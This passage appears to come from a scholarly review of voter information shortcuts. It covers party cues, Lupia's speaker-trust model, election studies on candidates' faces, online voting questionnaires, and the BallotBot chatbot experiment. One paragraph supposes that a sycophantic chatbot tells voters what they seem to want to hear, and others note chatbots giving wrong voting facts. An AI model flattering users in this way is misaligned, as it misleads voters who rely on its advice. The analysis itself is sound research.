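People make the same mistake about real senators. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, used a 2006 national survey that asked people how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills. Politically interested people were the most likely to know a senator's vote when it followed the party line, but also the most likely to get it wrong when the senator had broken with the party. Some of their correct answers may therefore have been guesses based on the senator's party, since assuming that senators always follow their party gives the right answer whenever they do. Donnelly (2019), in *Yea or Nay*, used similar data and found that senators generally gain nothing by breaking with their party. The great majority of people in the other party still believe that the senator voted the party line, even when they would have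 welcomed the actual vote.

Kuklinski and Quirk (2000), in *Reconsidering the Rational Public*, criticised political scientists for being too hopeful about shortcuts, which they expected people to misuse often. They distinguish the case for shortcuts from a second defence of ignorant electorates, which holds that individual errors cancel out in the vote total. The Senate results weaken both defences. Everyone who applies the party label to the same rebel senator makes the same mistake, so a widely shared cue can produce correlated errors even without AI. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023), in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, point out that how much skill it takes to apply a party label is still in dispute.

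### When it is reasonable to trust a speaker

An endorsement helps only if the voter listens to the right endorser. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins worked out when a person should believe someone whose motives and knowledge are uncertain. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) presents the argument as a game between a speaker and a voter.

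The voter must choose between two options and doesn't know which is better for her. The speaker tells her that the first option is better or worse than the second, and he is free to lie. She is unsure whether he knows the answer (probability *k*) and whether he wants the outcome that is good for her (probability *c*). A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. A speaker who doesn't know says whatever he thinks will get him the outcome he wants.

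Lupia proves that the voter has reason to follow the advice only if *c* is above one half and *k* is above zero. The simplest case shows why. Suppose that beforehand each option is equally likely to be the better one. Then the chance that the advice is right is

*k* × *c* + (1 − *k*) × ½ = ½ + *k* × (*c* − ½)

The first term covers a speaker who knows the answer and shares the voter's interests. The second covers a speaker who doesn't know the answer and is right half the time by luck. A speaker who knows the answer but has opposing interests adds nothing, because his advice is always wrong. If *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.8, the advice is right 77% of the time. If *c* drops to 0.5, the advice is no better than a coin toss, however much the speaker knows. A voter who already has good reasons to prefer one option should switch only if the speaker is more reliable than that.

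The voter acts on her own estimates of *k* and *c*, and those estimates may be wrong. A speaker can persuade her merely by seeming knowledgeable and friendly. She chooses well only if he really is both or she has enough other information to correct him.

Three outside forces can compensate for an unreliable speaker. One is verification, the chance *v* that the voter learns the truth regardless of what the speaker says. With *k* at 0.9 and *c* at only 0.2, the advice alone is right 23% of the time. If *v* is one half, the figure rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.23, or about 62%, so she does better to listen than to guess. The second is a penalty for lying, which gives the speaker a reason not to make false statements. The third is costly effort. If speaking takes effort, a speaker's decision to do it shows that the outcome matters to him.

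Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with coin tosses. One participant earned a dollar for each toss predicted correctly, and another advised "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined what the adviser knew and whether the adviser earned money when the predictor was right or when the predictor was wrong. Some trials added a penalty for lying, a charge for speaking or a chance of verification. They also set up trials in which the adviser, according to the model, would persuade people without helping them choose well. Lupia concludes that, in a range of such set-ups, people can choose competently without detailed knowledge.

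They also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people about spending on new prisons. A fifth heard the question with no mention of a speaker. The rest first heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Respondents rated how much the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him on politics. Lupia argues that these two perceptions determine a speaker's influence, and that a shared ideology matters because it leads people to expect the speaker to agree with them and to be knowledgeable.

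### A chatbot as the speaker

Those experiments used human speakers, so applying the model to a chatbot is an inference, though there is direct evidence on some points.

A chatbot's *k* varies from race to race, since its sources contain far more about a presidential candidate than about a candidate for county judge. Journalists found chatbots giving wrong voting facts just before the 2026 midterms, which is evidence that *k* can fall well short of one. Users probably find it hard to notice where *k* is low, because a chatbot writes as fluently about the judicial candidate as about the presidential one. When material on a local candidate is scarce, the model may also fill the gap from the party label. It would then make the same error about a candidate who breaks with the party as the well-informed respondents did in the Senate study. Both guesses are plausible, but the shortcut experiments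 did not test them.

Common interest is harder to judge. Motives matter in the model only because they determine which candidate the advice favours. Some voters may trust a chatbot because it has nothing to gain from either candidate's victory, but if its training text or search results favour one party, they get the same slanted advice as from a speaker who wants that party to win. The company behind the chatbot wants people to keep using it and may care how the next government regulates AI, but the model cannot show whether either interest affects recommendations. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to say what the user seems to want to hear, would also seem to share the user's interests more than it does.

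Voters usually know which way a union's or a newspaper's advice leans. A union member can follow the union's endorsement, and an employer can read the same endorsement and vote the other way. California's drivers could likewise look at the insurance industry's position and vote against it. In the arithmetic above, a speaker with *k* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2 is right 23% of the time, so a voter who does the opposite is right 77% of the time, the same as if she followed a friend with *c* at 0.8. A speaker who expected this could mislead her by telling the truth, but a union that endorses in public cannot fool its opponents without also fooling its members.

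A voter can't tell whether to reverse a chatbot's advice if she doesn't know which way it tilts. Suppose she thinks the chatbot's *c* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Her estimate averages 0.5, so the advice is worthless to her, even though it would be useful to anyone who knew the tilt. Voters could learn the tilt from published tests of chatbots, provided that they hear of the tests and the model has not changed since.

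A chatbot's one large advantage over an endorser is that it can start from the voter's own priorities and explain its reasoning. A union compares candidates on the issues the union cares about, which is little help to a member who votes mainly on abortion. A chatbot's *c* could therefore be higher in principle than any organisation's, but whether it is higher in practice depends on how well its recommendations fit the views people give it.

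Links make an answer easy to check, but an individual voter has little reason to follow them. Rivals and reporters do much of the checking in public life, reading a newspaper's endorsement and attacking it if it is wrong. They never see most of a chatbot's answers, which are given in private and worded differently for each user. Researchers can send a model thousands of invented profiles, as Miyazaki and Hall did in Japan, but they learn only what it typically answers, not what it told a particular voter. Curated chatbots are easier for outsiders to check because the documents behind their answers are open to read.

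Penalties probably work less well on chatbots than on human speakers. A union leader who endorses an enemy of the members may lose the next union election. AI companies risk bad publicity, and in Brazil they face the electoral court's ban on voting advice. But in the model, penalties deter a speaker who knows the truth and is tempted to hide it. When a chatbot confuses two candidates for sheriff, usually nobody intended to deceive. The threat of a penalty can then help only by giving the company a reason to find and fix such errors, which someone has to notice first.

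The effort behind a chatbot's recommendation gives voters almost no reason to trust it. The $65 million that insurers spent on the California measures was a sign that the measures mattered a great deal to them. A chatbot will compare candidates for a water board as readily as candidates for president, at very little cost to the company, so voters can't judge the stakes from the fact that it made a recommendation. For the same reason, length and detail are weaker signs of effort than they used to be.

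Chatbots may or may not help the less informed voters whom shortcuts seemed to hurt in the mock campaigns. A chatbot can explain what an endorsement implies, which those voters may not have understood. But getting good advice also takes some political knowledge. When Claude at first didn't recommend anyone, Mia Taylor knew what to ask for, but someone who follows politics less closely might have stopped there.

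Much of this matters most in small races. *The more you know* (Bernhard and Freeder, 2018) points out that primaries and local elections often lack familiar cues, which leaves voters to search for information on their own. A voter could ask a chatbot who has endorsed each candidate instead of asking whom to choose. She may already know what the endorsers want, and a false report of an endorsement is fairly easy to expose. If no one she has heard of has made an endorsement, she may have only the chatbot's recommendation, with nothing to compare it against.

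## Judging candidates' competence from their faces

A voter who has never heard of a candidate's endorsers may still have seen the candidate's face on television or a leaflet. People form an impression of character from a face almost at once, and researchers have tested whether these impressions affect elections.

Todorov and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed participants pairs of black-and-white head shots and asked which person looked more competent. Each pair showed the winner and the runner-up in a race for the US Congress. If a participant recognised either face, the researchers discarded the judgment. They counted how often the candidate who looked more competent to most participants had won. Ballew and Todorov (2007), in *Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments*, did the same for races for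 state governor, but showed the faces much more briefly.

| Races | Time participants saw the faces | Races won by the more competent-looking candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 95 Senate races, 2000–2004 | No limit | 71.6% |
| 600 House races, 2002 and 2004 | No limit | 66.8% |
| Senate races between candidates of the same sex and race, 2000–2004 | 1 second | 67.6% |
| 89 governors' races, 1995–2002 | 0.1 seconds | 59.6% |
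| The same 89 races | 0.25 seconds | 68.5% |
| The same 89 races | No limit | 62.9% |
| 35 governors' races, 2006 | No limit | 68.6% |
| 29 Senate races, 2006 | No limit | 72.4% |

Random guessing would pick the winner 50% of the time. The researchers collected the judgments for 2004 and 2006 before election day, so the results could not have influenced them. The differences between the three exposure times for governors are small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, Ballew and Todorov told some participants to think carefully and make a good judgment. The candidate these participants judged more competent won 60% of 55 races, compared with 70.9% when participants judged quickly. The link between faces and election results seems to come from first impressions.

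These hit rates pool the judgments of dozens of people. In the first governors' experiment, individual participants picked the winner only 57% of the time on average. Incumbents won 89% of the House races in the 2005 study, so betting on the incumbent would have worked far better than judging by faces. But incumbency does not fully explain the link between looks and winning. Across 124 governors' races, the more competent-looking candidate won 67.7% of those in which an incumbent was re-elected and 62.9% of the rest.

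Studies disagree about which impression matters. Todorov and colleagues found that ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership predicted the vote, while ratings of honesty and likability did not, and attractiveness added almost nothing once they accounted for competence. In the 2016 House races, however, attractiveness predicted vote share but perceived competence did not, according to PsyPost's *Study suggests that attractive candidates for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2020). *Effects of masculinity vs. femininity on competence judgement of politician faces* still describes competence as the most consistent predictor. Attractiveness and perceived competence are hard to separate because people tend to credit attractive candidates with other good qualities.

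### Whether looks cause votes

Faces could predict results even if no voter cared about looks. Suppose competent-looking people have better careers and can wait for a seat they might win. Parties would then run competent-looking challengers in close races and whoever was willing in hopeless ones. Candidates who looked less competent would lose more often, but only because they ran in races that were harder to win.

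In *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes* (2009), Atkinson, Enos and Hill estimated how competent 972 congressional candidates looked and found that the party out of office tended to run more competent-looking candidates in more competitive races. After they accounted for competitiveness and voters' own party, a Senate challenger's face still made a difference of about 4 points among independents and 1 to 3 points among partisans. The challenger's face did not decide the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. Landwehr and Wänke's *Face-to-face* (2023), a study of 1,458 candidates, also found a difference of a few points, enough to matter only in close races.

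In *Looking the Part*, Lenz and Lawson (2011) tested whether candidates' looks matter most to people who know little about politics but often see candidates on television, as they should if voters use faces in place of knowledge. The selection of candidates would not easily explain this pattern. A hard-working candidate might get both a flattering photograph and more votes, but has no obvious reason to do especially well with that group.

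Lenz and Lawson combined Ballew and Todorov's ratings of how competent the 2006 candidates looked with a large survey of voting intentions, which included 21 questions on political knowledge. Among the least informed quarter of respondents, they compared those who watched more television than the median with those who watched less. In governors' races, a 10-point rise in the share of raters who thought a candidate looked more competent was associated with an increase in vote share of 3.2 points among heavy viewers and 1.1 points among light viewers. In Senate races, the increases were 5.5 and 4.0 points. Among better-informed respondents, heavy and light viewers did not differ consistently. The pattern remained after accounting for party, ideology, campaign spending, incumbency, the candidates' experience and how competitive the race was.

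This group is small, so even a large effect within it changes the overall vote much less. By these estimates, a candidate for governor who looks more competent to 70% of raters instead of 50% gains 6.4 points among poorly informed heavy viewers. If these viewers are an eighth of voters, that adds about 0.8 points to the candidate's total, or less if many of them stay home. Respondents chose how much television they watched, so heavy viewers may differ from light ones in ways the survey did not measure.

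Ahler and colleagues (2017), in *Face Value?*, solved that problem with an experiment. Shortly before real primaries and general elections, they randomly gave some voters ballots with the candidates' photographs and others ballots without. The photographs raised the vote for candidates whose appearance other people had rated more highly. Lenz (2013) explains in *Does Candidate Appearance Matter* that a candidate's hard work cannot account for this, because it would affect voters with and without photographs equally. The same is true of the party's choice of candidate.

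In general elections, the photographs influenced voters with little political knowledge but did not appear to influence those with a lot. In primaries, they influenced even knowledgeable voters and strong partisans. That makes sense if voters rely on looks when they have little else to distinguish the candidates, since everyone in a party primary has the same party label.

The experiment is strong evidence that candidates' looks can change votes when people see their faces while choosing. It is weaker evidence about ordinary American elections, where the ballot has no pictures and voters have to remember a face they saw elsewhere. In *Facing the Voters*, Johns and Shephard (2011) ran hypothetical British elections with candidates' pictures either on campaign material alone or on the ballot paper as well. Appearance had a significant effect only when the pictures were on the ballot.

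### Elections with photographs on the ballot

Some real ballots carry photographs. In 2001 and 2002, English neighbourhoods elected local boards to distribute money for community projects. The contests were nonpartisan, with little campaigning and almost no press coverage. The organisers added photographs to help voters recognise people who were active locally. Lau and Redlawsk, in their work on shortcuts, had likewise asked why a ballot that shows party labels should not also show each candidate's picture.

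Banducci, Karp and colleagues (2008), in *Ballot Photographs as Cues in Low-Information Elections*, studied 212 candidates on 20 of these ballots. In an online survey, 521 people rated candidates from their photographs on attractiveness and on traits such as competence, leadership and trustworthiness. The estimated chance of winning was more than 70 percentage points higher for a candidate with the highest trait rating than for one with the lowest. Among the 108 candidates whose experience was on record, experience made little difference. White candidates were much more likely to win than nonwhite candidates with the same ratings.

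This is by far the largest effect in these studies. It comes from comparing extremes, and it may partly reflect selection, since candidates who took the election seriously probably also sent in better photographs. None of the roughly 17 candidates without a photograph won, and some of them may hardly have campaigned. But most voters in these obscure contests had little besides the ballot to go on, so the pictures plausibly mattered a great deal. Banducci and colleagues could not tell whether the votes were correct in Lau and Redlawsk's sense.

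Results from other places with ballot photographs are mixed. In Ecuador's 2019 municipal elections, where voters faced many candidates, *The effects of candidate appearance on electoral success* found that attractiveness helped, particularly for candidates in the most prominent part of the ballot. In Australia's Northern Territory, Leigh (2009) found no clear effect of beauty but a strong effect of skin colour. Lighter-skinned candidates got more votes where few Indigenous people lived, and darker-skinned candidates got more where many did. Leigh's explanation is that voters took skin colour as a sign of another trait, which they valued only if they had it themselves. A photograph shows race, age and sex as well as giving any impression of competence, and voters may react to all of them.

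### Whether competent-looking people are competent

Todorov and colleagues found no good evidence that people judge character accurately from faces, though relying on faces would be a reasonable shortcut if competent-looking candidates governed better. They cite research in which ratings of intelligence from photographs correlated with IQ scores at below 0.18, and only at certain ages. Even that weak link came from attractiveness, which was slightly related to IQ in the same data. Other research found that baby-faced people look less competent than average but tend to be more intelligent. Military cadets who looked dominant reached higher ranks, but they had not done better in their studies, their physical training or their instructors' ratings of leadership.

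This evidence concerns people in general or cadets, not officeholders. Lenz and Lawson noted in 2011 that researchers had not yet examined whether appealing-looking candidates make more effective public servants. Such a study would be hard to interpret because it could include only candidates who won. If looking competent wins votes, a competent-looking candidate can reach office with less ability than other candidates would need. Competent-looking officeholders could then be worse at the job on average than their colleagues, even if looks and ability were unrelated in the population.

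Faces may still carry a little information about candidates in particular. In the 2006 races, Lenz and Lawson found strong correlations among looks, spending, experience and the other advantages they measured. A voter who knew nothing else about the candidates and picked the more competent-looking one would therefore have chosen the more experienced candidate more often than not. That could be because strong candidates and competent-looking candidates both run in winnable races, as Atkinson and colleagues found. It could also be because good looks helped some candidates win earlier elections, which gave them real experience.

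### Shared impressions before AI

A candidate's face can lead many voters into the same mistake, as can a chatbot that misjudges the candidate. When Ballew and Todorov asked 64 students to compare the 2006 candidates, the share who thought the Democrat looked more competent ranged from 8% to 84% across Senate races. The standard deviation between races was about 20 points, compared with about 6 if each student had tossed a coin, so the students were reacting to the same features in the same way.

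That agreement extends across countries to some degree. *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences* reports that 40 white and 40 Korean participants judged the faces of both American and Korean candidates. The average participant picked the winner in 54.6% of the American races and 54.2% of the Korean ones, which is not a significant difference. These figures are low because they describe individual judges, and similar hit rates do not prove that the two groups chose the same faces. But people who knew nothing about a country's politics could still pick its winners slightly more often than chance, which would be surprising if each culture judged faces differently.

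Errors from judging faces may favour the political right. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, reports that people have rated politicians on the right as more attractive in Europe, the United States and Australia, and that this helps conservative parties. Berggren, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2017), in *The Right Look*, likewise found that conservative politicians look better and that voters reward them for it. The American ratings for 2006 lean slightly the same way. On average, about 46% of raters thought the Democrat looked more competent in governors' races, and 45% thought so in Senate races. Voters also treat beauty as a sign of conservatism, so some may be guessing a candidate's policies from their face.

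The case for worrying about chatbots is therefore incomplete if it assumes that voters' mistakes now cancel out. Some of those mistakes already favour the same candidate within a race, and a chatbot that replaced them with smaller or less uniform mistakes would improve the result. But a chatbot that leans towards one party could favour it in every race on the ballot, whereas most of the error from judging faces evens out between the parties over many races, because the better-looking candidate is sometimes a Democrat and sometimes a Republican.

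### Whether reading about candidates displaces their looks

When a voter asks a chatbot to compare two candidates, it usually answers in text, which gives the voter something other than faces to go on. This should help most where looks now matter most, mainly in low-information races. Looks had a very large effect in the English board elections, and in the ballot experiment they influenced even knowledgeable voters in primaries, though not in general elections. Lenz and Lawson found a larger effect for senators than for governors, and they point out that Senate races get less local coverage. In a race for governor, a well-informed voter probably makes few face-based errors that a chatbot could correct.

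Even in an obscure race, candidates' looks can sway only voters who have seen them. Many Americans choose a county judge from a list of names without having seen any of the candidates. They may go by a familiar surname or the order of the list, and a chatbot would displace those habits rather than a reliance on looks. Looks should matter most in races where voters see the candidates but learn little else about them, such as a mayoral primary with many posters and television advertisements, or any obscure race with photographs on the ballot.

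Two older findings suggest that what people hear or read about a candidate can reduce the influence of the candidate's appearance. Ballew and Todorov describe an experiment by Daniel Benjamin and Jesse Shapiro, who showed people ten-second clips of governors' debates and asked who would win the election. People did better than chance with the sound off or muffled, but not with it on, perhaps because they then paid attention to the candidates' party and policies instead. In the 2005 study, participants who voted on faces alone mostly chose the candidate who looked more competent. Competence judgments had a correlation of 0.83 with those votes but only 0.56 with real votes, and Todorov and colleagues suggest that the other information real voters had weakened the effect. Neither finding is about people who saw a face first and read about the candidate afterwards. Todorov and colleagues expect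 such voters to correct their first impression too little, because it affects how they interpret what they learn later.

Candidates' looks could also influence the advice a chatbot gives in text, even if the voter never sees a photograph. *Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks?* discusses how appearance could win votes through voters' own reactions and through media coverage. If reporters write more about appealing candidates, a chatbot that searches the local press will find more about those candidates too. Its answer may also give weight to experience and incumbency, which good looks may have helped a candidate gain.

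No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether using a chatbot makes voters rely less on candidates' appearance. Researchers could fairly easily run one by showing everyone the candidates' photographs, letting a random half consult a chatbot, and checking whether the better-looking candidates did less well among that half. A low-information primary would be a good setting, since the effect might be too small to detect in a general election for governor.

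No published study seems to have tested whether candidates' faces affect the recommendations of chatbots that read images, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A voter can photograph a leaflet or an illustrated ballot and ask for advice, so the chatbot may receive the candidates' faces along with the text. Researchers have trained image models on human ratings of faces and used them to score candidates' photographs for traits such as dominance, so software can learn to imitate these impressions. Researchers could test chatbots by sending one the same leaflet twice, with the candidates' photographs swapped the second time. If the recommended candidate changed, the chatbot would be making the same mistake as voters who judge candidates by their faces.

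## What online voting questionnaires did to knowledge and choice

Voting advice applications rank parties on policy alone. The oldest, the Dutch StemWijzer, came out on paper in 1989 and online in 1998. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has run a licensed version, the Wahl-O-Mat, since 2002. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that people used the Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, and that more than 80 countries have at least one such tool.

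### From statements to a ranking

The Wahl-O-Mat turns opinions into a ranked list in five steps.

1. An editorial team chooses the statements, usually 38 of them, on current policy questions.
2. Each party answers every statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".
3. The user answers the same statements, skips any she likes, and marks those that should count double.
4. The program gives a party two points for the same answer as the user's, one point if only one of the two is neutral, and none if they are opposed.
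5. It divides each party's points by the highest total possible and lists the parties in order.

Atkinson and Saproza describe this as a proximity model weighted by importance, much like the congruence formula. Here is a short version with invented parties and no double weights.

| Statement | User | Party A | Party B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree | Agree | Agree | 2 | 2 |
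| Build more wind turbines | Agree | Agree | Agree | 2 | 2 |
| Bring back conscription | Disagree | Disagree | Neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Open shops on Sundays | Disagree | Agree | Neutral | 0 | 1 |

Party B comes first, with 70% to Party A's 60%. With the same opinions from the user, Party A would win by three to two if the rule counted only identical answers, or by 100% to 83% under the original rule if the editors had left out the last two statements.

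Some other builders work out the parties' positions from official documents instead of asking the parties, and some give every statement equal weight, as Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) explain in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*.

### Who uses them

Session counts overstate the number of users, because one person may fill in a questionnaire several times. In *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026) instead used surveys taken after 48 national elections in 15 democracies between 2003 and 2024. In the most recent elections, the share of people who said they had used such a questionnaire ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland. Election surveys tend to ask about the tools only once they are popular, so these countries are not typical.

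People use online voting questionnaires more where more parties compete. People with a university education are about 20 percentage points more likely to use one than people with only primary schooling, and high political interest adds about 15 points. A 60-year-old is about 20 points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old. The age and interest gaps have narrowed, but the typical user is still young, highly educated, interested in politics and left-leaning.

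### Turnout and self-selection

This profile makes it hard to tell what effect the tools have. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. On average, the odds of voting were 1.87 times as high for users as for non-users. If 70% of non-users vote, 81% of users do. They find some of the reported effects hard to believe, since people spend only a few minutes on these websites and even door-to-door canvassing raises turnout by only about 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

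A gap this size can appear even if the tool has no effect on turnout. Suppose half of an electorate is interested in politics, and 90% of this half vote and 40% use the tool. In the other half, 60% vote and 10% use the tool. Four out of five users come from the interested half, so turnout is 84% among users and 72% among non-users, an odds ratio of about 2. Researchers can adjust for interest if they have measured it well, but not for traits the survey didn't measure.

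Randomized experiments avoid the problem because researchers randomly choose whom to invite to use the tool. The table gives Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | 1.87 (1.50–2.33) | 1.24 (0.90–1.72) |
| Changed party | 1.44 (1.16–1.78) | 1.04 (0.87–1.25) |

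Later work mostly confirms that the tools do little for turnout. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, ran the largest experiment of this type, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European election, and found no effect on turnout. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021), by Benesch and three co-authors, compared Swiss cantons with and without the questionnaire smartvote, which was introduced at different times across cantons. It also found no effect on turnout. Voters did split their ballots between parties more often, but no party seemed to benefit. In Cyprus, however, Ioannidis found in *The power of alignment* that personalized results raised the likelihood of taking part by up to 10 points, though they did not move people towards parties closer to their views.

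### What users learn

The evidence on knowledge is thinner. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four studies, and the average gain was small and could be zero. The one experiment among them, *Do online voter guides empower citizens*, by Munzert and three co-authors, followed over 1,000 Germans in 2017 and found that people learned more about the parties' positions but did not vote differently. Frese and colleagues quizzed people several weeks after they had used the tool and found no gain. In a Flemish experiment that Garzia and colleagues describe, a standard questionnaire did not improve young people's knowledge of party positions, but one designed for their age group did. Builders have begun adding chatbots that explain the statements.

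These quizzes may measure the wrong kind of knowledge. A voting questionnaire mainly tells people which parties are close to their views, and someone can learn that the Greens are her best match without learning anything about their tax policy. The ranking thus works as an information shortcut.

### Whether people follow the ranking

Early experiments on vote choice were discouraging, but many had little chance of detecting an effect. Frese and colleagues report that in the best-known Swiss experiment, 83% of people invited to use smartvote did so, but so did 69% of those not invited. If the tool had changed the behaviour of one user in ten, the two groups would have differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

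Pianzola, Trechsel and colleagues gave an early account of that experiment, with about 2,000 students, in *The Effect of Voting Advice Applications (VAAs) on Political Preferences* (2012). After correcting statistically for the small difference in use, they found that smartvote strengthened support for the party people already preferred. The published version, *Impact of Personalized Information on Vote Intention* (2019), reports the same result and adds that users considered more parties as possible choices.

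Most experiments counted how many people switched parties, which would miss much of the advice's effect. Advice confirms some people's choices and unsettles others', so the number of switchers can stay the same while more voters end up with a party that fits them. A better test is whether people move towards the parties at the top of their own results. *Does Personalized Information on Issue Congruence Affect Voting Preferences?* (Germann, Gemenis and Mendez, 2022) tested this in live questionnaires in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK. A random half of the users rated the parties before seeing their results, and the rest rated them afterwards. A strong match raised the stated likelihood of voting for a party by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone saw their results in the end, so the experiments could not measure how long the effect lasted.

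In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues followed about 3,350 people through the 2024 British general election. The survey sent half of them to a questionnaire called WhoGetsMyVote, and 99.7% completed it because they needed a code from its results page to finish the survey and get paid. The others answered the same 25 policy questions without seeing any results, so the researchers also knew which party the tool would have ranked first for them.

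| Effect on the top-ranked party | Immediately | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seems on policy (0–10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share choosing it (percentage points) | +3.7 | +3.0 | +1.6 |

The final figure, for actual votes, is small enough to be due to chance. The tool raised the share voting for the top-ranked party by 6.7 points among people who had been undecided, but had almost no effect on those who had already chosen. Britain's electoral system may also have reduced the effect. When the researchers counted tactical voters as voting for the party they really preferred, the overall effect rose from 1.6 to 3 points. They again found no effect on turnout, and none on the number of people who switched parties.

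These participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 users of the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, the immediate rise in the likelihood of voting for the top-ranked party was about half as large.

Frese and colleagues got a similar result in a different way. About 18% of people switched parties whether or not they had received an invitation. But the researchers also had each user's results, so they could compare parties that narrowly came first with parties that narrowly missed. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. The estimate loses statistical significance when they narrow the comparison to about half its original range. Hix helped develop the tool.

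Frese and colleagues conclude that the tool improved the quality of people's choices. Their comparison is better evidence that people follow the ranking than that they choose better, because when two parties are almost tied, picking the one on top barely improves the fit. In a near-tie, changing a single statement can also change which party comes first.

### One method for millions of users

If the Wahl-O-Mat's statements or its rule favour a party, they favour it in millions of results at once.

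Walgrave and colleagues tested how much the choice of statements affects a questionnaire's voting advice. In 2007, the builders of a Belgian tool, Doe De Stemtest, put 50 possible statements to a random sample of 1,000 citizens and kept 36. Walgrave and colleagues used the citizens' answers to simulate 500,000 of the roughly 938 billion possible selections of 36 statements. Each party's share of the advice differed substantially from one selection to another.

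Walgrave and colleagues also cite Dutch figures. The Christian Democrats received 11% of StemWijzer's recommendations in 2002, 3% in 2003 and 15% in 2006, while the Socialist Party went from 12% to 8% to 15%. Parties and users change over time, but they doubt that either changed this much in four years. In another comparison, the same sample of citizens used two tools in 2006, so change over time cannot explain the differences. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of them and Kieskompas to only 12%. StemWijzer recommended the Christian Democrats to 13% and Kieskompas to 21%.

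Some of these effects are predictable. In *A perfect match?* (2014), Lefevere and Walgrave found that including more statements on left-right issues matches left-wing voters with left-wing parties and right-wing voters with right-wing parties more often, but also favours parties with more extreme positions.

The advice also depends on the rule used to match voters with parties. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, used StemWijzer users' answers to recalculate their results under other rules. With a different model of the distance between voters and parties, a majority would have received different advice. How often each party came first also depended strongly on the rule.

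It is hard to say which design is right. Some researchers have judged tools by how closely each party's share of the recommendations matches its share of the vote, but a tool could do well by this measure by repeating the mistakes voters already make.

The effect on an election is probably small, because most users don't change their vote. Switching from Kieskompas to StemWijzer raised the Socialists' share of the advice by 16 points. If undecided users made up a tenth of the electorate and responded as strongly as the undecided British voters did, a design change with that effect would gain a party about 0.1 points of the national vote. Walgrave, Van Aelst and Nuytemans (2006), in *Do the Vote Test*, likewise concluded that the Belgian tool won votes for some parties in 2004 and lost votes for others, but probably did not strongly affect the overall result. Politicians and journalists believed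 its influence was very large.

Builders can reply that their method is public. Louwerse and Rosema could recalculate StemWijzer's advice because the rule was explicit and they had the users' answers. Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave note in *The content and formulation of statements in VAAs* that many builders have also published their guidelines for choosing statements. A party that thinks the list is unfair can object to specific statements and propose others. Publication doesn't make the list neutral, and few users will read the guidelines. But a user who doubts her result can fill in a rival questionnaire, and if a different party comes first, she can compare the two lists of statements to see why.

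## What voters learn from a chatbot and whether they vote differently

A voting questionnaire can show people which party is closest to their views, but it teaches them few facts. A chatbot can also explain what a ballot measure would do, or where a party stands on the one issue a voter cares about. Researchers have tested whether people answer political questions better with a chatbot open, whether they remember the answers later, and whether they vote differently. One of these outcomes can occur without the others. For example, someone may get every answer right with the chatbot's help, forget the answers within a week, and vote as they had already planned.

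### Finding answers with the chatbot open

The most detailed experiment took place in California before the November 2024 election. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher describe a chatbot that answered only from the state's official voter guide. For each question, a program found the relevant passages and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024, which wrote the answer. The guide is 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each proposition (statewide ballot measure). Of the participants who had received the guide, 54% said they usually or always read it, and 44% found it clear.

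The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters through a paid survey site. They randomly assigned each person one of three propositions: one to raise the minimum wage, one to allow more local rent control, and one to increase penalties for some drug and theft crimes. A random half got BallotBot, and the others got the guide's section on their proposition as a web page. Everyone then took a five-question quiz with their source open beside it, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two basic questions had answers on the first page or two of the section. Three in-depth questions, such as one about the share of Californians who live in places that already have rent control, required more reading.

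A week later, 1,169 of the participants took a similar quiz without access to the source. After the election, 913 reported whether and how they had voted. The BallotBot column below shows the guide group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions correct, source open | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions correct, source open | 75.7% | 89.4% |
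| Questions correct a week later, no source | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| Voted on the assigned proposition | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Voted yes on the minimum wage | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Voted yes on rent control | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Voted yes on criminal penalties | 52.7% | 61.7% |

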